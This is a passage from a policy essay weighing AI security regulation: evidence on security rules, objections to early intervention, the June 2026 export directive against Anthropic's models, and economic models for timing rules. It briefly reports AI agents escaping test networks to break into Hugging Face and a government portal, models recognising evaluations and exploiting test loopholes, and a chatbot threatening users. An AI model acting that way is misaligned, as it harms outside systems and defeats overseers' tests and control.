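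| Direct warnings about a flaw | Randomised, one flaw | 40 percent fixed it, against 27 percent | High for ordinary software, low for models |
| Breach notification | Several comparisons between states | 3 to 10 percent less reported identity theft, but no fall in breaches | Moderate |
| Repair deadlines | One comparison of unlike organisations | About 15 points more fixed on time | High for ordinary software, low for models |
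| Basic security certificates | Checks against known flaws, and insurance claims | Promising, but the size is unknown | Moderate |
| Confidential reports and independent investigation | Aviation's history, without a control group | Plausible | Moderate to high |
| Government testing of AI models | Individual cases | Some repairs | Direct |
| Voluntary AI commitments | Scores for disclosure | Uneven, and weakest on model weights | Direct |
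| AI incident reporting, compulsory audits and shutdown powers | None yet | Not yet tested | Direct |

Periodic paperwork without checks on the systems themselves has the strongest evidence against it, but that evidence consists only of case histories. Notification laws come next, if their purpose is to prevent breaches rather than to help victims. The measures in the bottom row have not been proven to work, but there is also no evidence that they fail.

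Evidence on whether AI security rules work will not automatically accumulate with time. Researchers could study breach notification because fifty states adopted their laws at different times, affecting thousands of companies, whereas nearly every AI law will apply to the same handful of frontier developers at once. A government could still measure a rule's effect by inspecting developers' test networks on randomly chosen dates, starting before the rule takes effect and continuing afterward, and recording how many escape routes it finds.

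## What is the case against early intervention?

No study yet shows that compulsory audits, incident reports or shutdown powers make AI more secure, and opponents of these measures expect some of them to do harm. Few opponents want governments to do nothing, and several want more public money for AI security. They mostly oppose licensing, which bars developers from releasing a model until an official approves it.

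Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation". The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he contrasted America's "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one that, he said, treats entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent. He credits America's lead in digital technology to Congress's decision in the 1990s to leave the internet largely unlicensed.

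Thierer's principle against early intervention makes an exception for concrete threats, which matters more now than when he testified in September 2025. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test networks and broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. One can therefore accept his principle and still support rules for those networks.

### Freezing bad practice

Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a pause on new AI rules. One reason for such a pause is that a rule reflects what engineers believed when it was written. For example, in the early 2000s NIST encouraged complicated passwords and regular changes. By 2017 it advised against forced changes, having concluded that they led people to choose weaker passwords. But the payment card industry's standard required a change every 90 days until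 2024.

AI practice changes faster than laws do. A law passed in early 2025 might have required every AI agent to use one of the prompt injection filters that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke later that year, and companies would still be paying to certify it.

Rules can also turn security into paperwork, as happened with the old federal documents that cost $1,400 a page. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) supports federal legislation but includes a recent example that helps the critics' case. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

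The best reply is to put the aim in the law and leave the methods to people who can revise them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for this. The bill sets no technical safety standards and leaves those judgments to its licensed verifiers. This mostly shifts the problem to the verifiers, who would still need some standard to judge by, and NIST's drafts are unfinished. King does criticise the bill's computing threshold, which officials could not lower. A duty to report an escaped agent would stay useful for longer, since it doesn't depend on how engineers build or contain the agent.

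### Who can afford the rules, and who writes them

Thierer quotes the line "paperwork favors the powerful". If complying with a law cost every company $5 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent.

Legislators can answer much of this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would apply only to developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Even the smallest of these would average over $300 million a year, so the $5 million would add about 1.5 percent to its spending. But exemptions create gaps. King points out that a new venture could spend more than $10 billion before it earned anything and still avoid the strictest review, because the bill requires high revenue as well as high spending.

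A shortage of AI verifiers would be harder to fix. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in a pseudonymous newsletter, describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage would stop new bridges as effectively as a ban. The bill would have GAO study the market for verifiers every year, which would reveal a shortage but would not train more verifiers.

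Critics also suspect that large companies ask for rules to hurt smaller ones. Vice President JD Vance suggested this in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Companies do try to shape these rules. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the week that Altman met congressional leaders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law.

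But companies can also use their influence to prevent rules. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites press reports that Trump postponed signing the June order after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed gave the government less time with each model. Capture is therefore a reason to disclose officials' meetings with developers and to hear from small firms and victims, but it isn't an argument against having rules.

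Sacks has also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether newcomers thrive in those industries. For example, two companies make most of the world's large airliners.

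### The race with other countries

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him more fully, arguing that falling behind increases the risks from adversaries and that leading would help America deal with them. On this view, a country that delays its own models loses security as well as sales, because a rival with the best model for finding software flaws will find them first. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* attributes a similar argument about China to Trump.

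How much a rule reduces a developer's lead over foreign rivals depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. If each finished model waits 30 days for a review while work on the next one continues, customers get every model a month late, but the lead doesn't keep shrinking. If rules instead slow research by 10 percent, the developer loses about 1.2 months of its lead every year, and the lead is gone in less than seven years.

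A lead is also worth much less if a rival can steal it. Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He was commenting on an OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, though he did not say that a state was behind it. Protecting weights serves his aim, even if the isolated networks needed to stop the best spies would slow researchers somewhat. China also regulates its developers, requiring them to register public chatbots before launch.

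Clayton rejects a pause in development but not safety measures. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he says that America "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". His argument is strongest against an open-ended review or a pause that only one country observes. Its weakness is that, if being first always matters more than a precaution, it rules out precautions no matter how large the lead is.

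### Keeping models from defenders

A model that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it. If a government review keeps the model from a hospital's software supplier while a criminal gets similar help from a foreign model, the review makes the hospital less safe.

Opponents compare this with the rules for medicines, which Americans can't buy until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that the administration was considering something similar for AI, but it later backed away from the idea. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. The agency then took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The newsletter cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs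 caused thousands of deaths a year.

The FDA's caution has also saved people. In the early 1960s it kept thalidomide off the American market while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. The AI Now Institute (2024) adds that the agency turned a trade full of quack remedies into one that patients trust, though it offers this history as lessons for AI rather than a plan to copy. Carpenter (2024) concedes that critics of an FDA for AI "may have it right", but questions what the phrase means, since it could describe almost any screening or licensing scheme. The review under the American AI Security Act would take 30 to 60 days rather than three years.

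Governments can reduce the harm to defenders by letting them use a model first, as the June order allows, but someone then has to choose which defenders get access. A large bank will probably be chosen before the volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of hospitals use. Altman accepts the need for extensive testing but dislikes the idea of the government picking customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

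### Resilience as an alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a more general alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which is to make society resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also doubt that governments can keep powerful models in a few hands for long, and they worry that trying would make everyone depend on a few companies.

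Their example is phishing. A request for a polite email about an invoice doesn't show whether the invoice is real, so a safeguard inside the model will miss many frauds. Email filters and strong log-ins work whatever model the fraudster uses. For the hospital, resilience would mean limiting what the booking agent can open and keeping enough clerks to take bookings without it.

This is a good case against relying on restrictions, but it leaves room for other government action, and Narayanan and Kapoor support monitoring of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in public service. Potential victims also pay for most of the resilience, while the developer whose carelessness makes it necessary saves money. Resilience helps least with irreversible harms, such as the release of an engineered virus. Slow adoption gives limited protection too, since OpenAI's agents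 needed only three days on Hugging Face's machines, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use them.

### Using the laws that exist

Clayton said on CNBC in September that consumer-protection law, product liability law and the Justice Department can already deal with harm from AI. Thierer quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI as they do to anything else. The White House's June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

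Existing law seems adequate for a criminal who uses a chatbot, because hacking a hospital is a crime whatever the tool. It works less well against a careless laboratory, because it offers little to the victim of an unintended break-in that causes only financial loss. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for audits by certified independent groups, with civil and criminal penalties for serious breaches.

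Representative Sam Liccardo proposes a middle course between imposing new duties on developers and imposing none. CAISI would define best practice for each category of risk, and a developer whose model met it would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. This would give developers a reason to improve without requiring them to get permission to release a model. But protection from liability gives little incentive to a company that nobody can successfully sue, so the scheme would be weakest where the victims are outsiders like Hugging Face. It would also protect companies that had stopped trying to improve if CAISI's definition became outdated.

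### Whether governments can be trusted with the job

Some objections are about the government itself. Few officials can test a frontier model, and governments have a poor security record. Background check records were stolen from the American government, and Britain has old, insecure systems. A government that collects copies of models and reports of unrepaired flaws also gives spies another place to steal them from.

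Bullock, by contrast, argues that the shortage of skill is a reason for the federal government to start building expertise now. AI could have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The government would have to respond, and it can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. The *Great American AI Act*, the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Thierer, who opposes most of what Bullock wants, also says that NIST and CAISI should oversee the security of frontier models and that Congress can give them more authority and funding.

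This argument supports paying for testers more than it supports giving them a veto. The risk of theft is easier to deal with, because testers can often work on the developer's computers without ever holding a copy of the weights.

More skill would not remove the NSA's conflict of interest over whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has had a public charter since 2017. An agency that finds a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to an office at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five business days to object. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies decides. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying against how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw and how much harm would follow. Each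 year it reviews the flaws it has chosen to keep secret.

The charter favours disclosure, but outsiders have little means of checking whether the government follows it. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to the first public figures, which do not include how many it kept secret. The process also exempts flaws covered by agreements with outside partners, and the June order allows nondisclosure terms when a developer lends the government a model. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover flaws found with such a model. A process that produced 39 disclosures in a year may also be unable to handle the volume from a model that finds hundreds of flaws in a week.

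Congress could require the government to report every flaw it finds using a borrowed model to whoever can fix it, and to publish how many flaws it keeps secret under the ordinary process. It could also assign the reviews to a civilian body. These measures would not stop an intelligence agency from buying the same model later and using it to search for flaws.

### The June 2026 export order

Control over releases can also give a president power over companies he dislikes. The best test of this risk so far came on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order stating that its testing scheme did not authorise compulsory licensing. That evening Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department which, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5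 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone.

Other sources confirm the main facts. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the Export Administration Regulations as the directive's legal authority. According to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, the New York Times saw the letter, which required a special licence to distribute the models anywhere in the world or share them with people who aren't American citizens.

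*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the trouble began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It adds that defenders do this every day. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, but the letter gave no details that anyone could use to check Anthropic's account.

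The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law mostly concerns things that cross a border, but the weights stayed in the United States and foreigners only used the model over the internet. Reddie explains that the government may have relied on the idea of a "deemed export", where showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even if this happens inside the United States.

On 26 June the department let named American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on releases of future models, and OpenAI had limited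 GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials. These arrangements gave the government something close to a licensing system, though no law had created one.

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the order. That doesn't show that the order was retaliation, but officials who publish neither a standard nor their reasons can't easily rebut the suspicion. Other developers may conclude that criticising the government is risky.

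The article in Neil Chilson's newsletter, *Out of Control*, treats the episode as worse than an FDA for AI. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, makes the same comparison for the libertarian Cato Institute. Yet the *Out of Control* article concludes that Congress should pass a law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Bullock reaches much the same conclusion from the other side of the debate, and Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also sees possible benefits in a federal framework if it overrides state laws.

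The case is therefore a stronger argument against unlimited discretion, which existing law turned out to allow, than against legislation. A statute could still be abused. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) warns that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Energy Department nationalise AI systems. As introduced, the bill asked the department to develop options, including nationalisation. That is less drastic, but it shows where a review could lead. A new law would also leave the old export powers in place unless Congress removed them, as Anthropic's draft bill would by forbidding other federal agencies to suspend a model.

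### What the objections apply to

The table applies the objections to three measures of increasing severity.

| Objection | Public testing, research and help | Compulsory incident reports | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen practice | Little, if budgets can change | Little, if the law describes the event and not its cause | Serious, because approval needs a fixed test |
| Costs and capture | Some, if favoured companies get the money | Little, with exemptions by size | Serious |
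| Losing the race | None, and better security may help | Little | Modest for 30 days, serious for an open-ended review |
| Defenders' access | None | None | Serious, unless defenders get the model early |
| Existing law is enough | Little, since laws don't supply testers | Some, where other laws already require a report | Some |
| Unskilled or insecure government | Some, through waste | Some, because reports can leak | Serious |
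| Flaws kept for spying | Serious if a spy agency does the testing | Some | Serious if a spy agency does the testing |
| Abuse of power | Little | Little | Serious |

Doubt about the government's competence is the only objection that applies to some degree to every measure, however well Congress designs it. Size limits, civilian testers and laws that specify an outcome instead of a method can reduce most of the other problems with testing and reports. Better design helps less with approval before release. A short deadline protects developers from delay, but it also forces an inexperienced agency to either refuse a model hastily or let it through unexamined.

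## Should a government act now or wait for better evidence?

If a government makes approval compulsory today, it may choose the wrong test, but if it waits, hospitals may already have dismissed the clerks who could take over from a faulty booking agent. This general problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge of Aston University, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around a technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, because a technology's effects become clear only once people use it widely.

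The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problem in AI, an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long for proof. But Collingridge expected the effects of a technology to become clearer with use, and some of the evidence about AI is getting harder to interpret. The report notes that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A government that waits a year will have more incidents to study, but its tests may be less reliable.

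Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. By that standard, offering a model over the internet is better than publishing its weights. Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026, but no one can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why comparing averages is not enough when a choice can't be undone. Suppose a dam would be worth £10 million, and the valley it would flood is worth either nothing or £18 million, with equal probability. The valley is worth £9 million on average, so building the dam looks slightly better. But a year's study would settle what the valley is worth, and the delay would cost £1 million. After the study, the government would either build the £10 million dam or keep the £18 million valley, with equal probability,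 for an average of £14 million. Subtracting the cost of the delay leaves £13 million, which is £3 million more than building now.

People often use this argument to support caution about new technology. It applies to publishing model weights and releasing an engineered virus, because no one can undo either. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, treats research itself as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

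Laws can also be hard to undo. Companies that have paid to comply with a licensing law may want to keep it because it holds back newcomers. If repeal is unlikely, Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason to wait before passing the law.

The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to correct, acting too early or waiting too long. A 30-day delay to a model's release ends on its own. A ban on publishing a model's weights hinders researchers while it lasts, but a government can lift the ban, whereas it can't reverse publication. A permanent licensing agency with a vague remit, however, could easily outlast the danger that led to its creation.

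### When is early action cheaper?

Suppose a rule about AI agents would cost £10 million to adopt now. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real. If it is, the expected loss during that year is £90 million, and adopting the rule late will cost £15 million. If it isn't, the government spends nothing.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Waiting has an expected cost of p × (90 + 15), or 105p, in millions of pounds. Acting now costs 10. Acting now is therefore cheaper if

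p > 10 / 105, or about 9.5 percent.

The threshold for acting is low because an unnecessary rule wastes £10 million, while an unnecessary delay costs an extra £95 million.

If the early rule also has lasting costs of £8 million, perhaps because it ties companies to an outdated method, acting now costs £18 million and the threshold rises to 18/105, or about 17 percent. If the rule also prevents only half of the loss during the year, the government still expects to lose £45 million times p after acting, and the threshold rises to 18/60, or 30 percent. This assumes that the weak rule spares the government the £15 million for late action. If the government has to pay that as well, the threshold is 40 percent.

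| Assumptions | Act now if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| Early rule costs £10 million and prevents the whole loss | 9.5 percent |
| It also has lasting costs of £8 million | 17 percent |
| It also prevents only half of the loss | 30 percent |
| The government also has to pay for late action | 40 percent |
| As in the first row, but the loss is £900 million | 1.1 percent |
| As in the first row, but the loss is £9 million | 42 percent |

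Two officials who both put the probability at 15 percent could therefore disagree about whether to act, because one expects lasting costs and the other doesn't. Much of the public dispute is also between people who could accept the formula but would put different estimates into it. Thierer's warnings about premature rules amount to a high estimate of the lasting costs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on models would stop many harms, so they would expect a rule to prevent a smaller share of the loss. Bullock expects the danger to national security to arrive soon, so he would estimate a larger loss from waiting.

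However, some of the disagreement is about values. The formula counts a 1 percent chance of losing £9 billion as equal to a certain loss of £90 million, but many people would pay extra to avoid the first. Others would object to weighing patients' lives against a software firm's costs at all.

The example also overstates the benefit of waiting by assuming that a year will settle the question. If the government learns nothing in that year, it will face the same choice again after risking a year's losses.

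### Two economic models

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a promising but possibly disastrous technology. In its model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

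In their main example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the industries using the technology can't give it up afterwards, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 percent.

The best policy in this example is to let the industries with the least potential for damage switch to the new technology first, and then let the others follow at an increasing rate. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay matters little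 when most of the benefits are far in the future.

That result depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4 percent, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8 percent. If only the discount rate changes, to 6 percent, their formula gives full adoption after about 24 years at the faster growth rate and 31 at the slower one, so the more promising technology is adopted sooner. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right values, and add that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse. The case for slow adoption depends less on the chosen values than any specific timeline does.

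Their policy advice depends less on these numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly, and perhaps in the wrong order. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler option is what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk industries use the technology freely while high-risk ones must wait. A hospital, for example, could use an agent to book appointments for some years before letting one choose cancer treatments.

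Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead assume that people learn both by waiting and by using the technology more. Too much use risks irreversible harm, but a complete halt prevents people from learning through limited use.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. The company may know more than the government and care less about harm to others. If such a company still chooses to stay below the cap, its caution leaves society at least as well off on average. The cap therefore gives the government the best possible guarantee against the worst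 case, without requiring it to know everything the company knows. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the government would still have reason to carry out later.

This reasoning supports a staged release, to a few hundred users before a few million. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the government can measure scale and enforce the cap perfectly. The scale of an AI model could mean its number of users, its computing power or what it can do. A cap on users would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during internal tests.

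### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also require companies to produce the evidence that officials are waiting for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986.

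Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 policies that would produce evidence, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute.

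One of their targets was a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its recommendations vague and complained that it did not disclose five authors' ties to industry. In July 2025, after this criticism, Bommasani and a slightly different group published a more specific proposal in *Science*, which did disclose such ties. They want governments to make large developers tell the public more about their safety practices, protect outside researchers from legal action, and track harm after release.

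The two sides are now fairly close. Bommasani and colleagues would encourage testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require independent assessments. They may also disagree about how much proof a substantive rule needs, but neither treats missing evidence as a reason to do nothing.

Nine of the 15 measures listed in *Pitfalls* require developers to write something down, which is a weakness of the list. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny by courts and the public to keep developers honest in these documents, and they point out that lawyers now advise companies not to put dangers in writing. But paperwork alone did little to improve security at American agencies, so inspectors should check at least some of what developers write against the actual systems.

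In the worked example, suppose that compulsory incident reports cost £1 million and let the government discover a real danger halfway through the year. If it acts at once, it loses £45 million instead of £90 million. The expected cost, in millions of pounds, is then 1 + 60p. That is less than the cost of waiting if the danger is more than about 2 percent likely, and less than the cost of the original £10 million rule if the danger is less than 15 percent likely. Between those probabilities, where people might otherwise argue about whether to act or wait, reports are the cheapest option. The weak rule, which costs £18 million and prevents half the loss, is more expensive than reports at any probability.

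But the government loses those savings if it spends the second half of the year passing a law, so it also needs to be able to act sooner.

### Can triggers keep up?

One way to act sooner is to agree in advance what will happen if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Under such an if-then commitment, a developer might promise that if its model can find and exploit flaws in hospital networks without help, it will meet a higher security level before release. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains that the tests work as tripwires, so nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive. People can agree on a response even if some expect the ability next year and others expect it in 2040. The paper also recommends giving states the power to verify and enforce developers' commitments, which are mostly voluntary.

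A trigger for government action gives enough warning only if AI abilities don't grow too much between the test and the response. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a similar measure of task length was doubling roughly every four months.

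Suppose agents become dangerous when they can reliably complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. The table shows how early a trigger would have to go off for protection to be ready in time.

| Time from trigger to protection | Trigger, if task length triples each year | Trigger, if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12-hour tasks | 9.5-hour tasks |
| 1 year | 5.3-hour tasks | 2-hour tasks |
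| 2 years | 1.8-hour tasks | 15-minute tasks |

If the trigger only starts work on a law that takes two years to write, then at the faster growth rate it would have to go off when agents can do 15-minute tasks, a level they had passed by February 2026. If the law already exists and companies have three months to comply, a trigger at 9.5-hour tasks would be early enough. Triggers can therefore work when abilities grow faster than legislatures can respond, but only if the legislature passes the law beforehand.

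The danger level of 16 hours is invented, and a long programming task isn't necessarily a dangerous one. The trend could also slow. Measurement errors matter more when progress is fast. If a test makes a model look half as capable as it is, and ability doubles every four months, the government loses four months of warning. Tests run on a small budget tend to underestimate ability, and so do tests that a model recognises as tests.

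Many governments also can't carry out the tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 40 percent of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. A country without its own testers could rely on another government's findings, if that government published them.

Computing power is much easier to measure, although the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous year's edition, calls it an unreliable proxy for risk. The two kinds of trigger could work together. A developer that used a large amount of computing power would have to let outsiders test its model, and only the test results would trigger expensive protection. If a large model proved harmless, its developer would have to do little beyond the testing. A small but dangerous model could still go untested, so the government would also need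 the power to order a test when it had other reasons for concern.

Officials can also come under pressure to raise a threshold once a model reaches it. By then the developer has spent heavily on training and customers are waiting, so both may ask for a slightly higher threshold. Publishing the threshold and requiring officials to explain any change would make it harder for them to agree.

Even a well-timed trigger only provides time, which somebody then has to use to improve security. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in September 2026 that governments were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. He added that exponential progress makes it much harder to catch up after falling behind. Yet most of the weaknesses he described were decades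 old, and the systems' owners had neglected them despite having plenty of time to fix them. A three-month delay before release will do little, for example, to protect a hospital that takes six months to install an update.

### Standby powers and expiry dates

Some dangers will not match any trigger that legislators thought of, so a legislature can also create a standby power that officials may use only in an emergency and for a short time. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case. A similar power over AI could let officials pause a test or a release while they investigated.

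A minister could misuse a standby emergency law by declaring an emergency for political reasons. But governments may do something similar without such a law, as the June 2026 export order against Anthropic showed. A standby law that defined an emergency, required evidence and set a time limit could have protected Anthropic better, provided officials could not use the old rules to bypass it.

Expiry dates address the opposite problem, rules that stay in force after they stop being useful. If a law lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it, its supporters have to show that it still works. This reduces the lasting costs in the worked example, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify acting early.

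However, legislators do not always use a renewal to reconsider the law. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Useful laws can lapse by accident, as the American law on sharing cyber threat information did in 2025. Companies may also delay expensive security measures if they expect the rule requiring them to expire soon.

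Expiry dates therefore make most sense for emergency orders and licensing, where an outdated rule or an abuse of power could do serious harm. A duty to report escaped agents imposes little burden and becomes more useful as reports accumulate, so a legislature would do better to schedule a review and keep the duty in force until it votes to change it.
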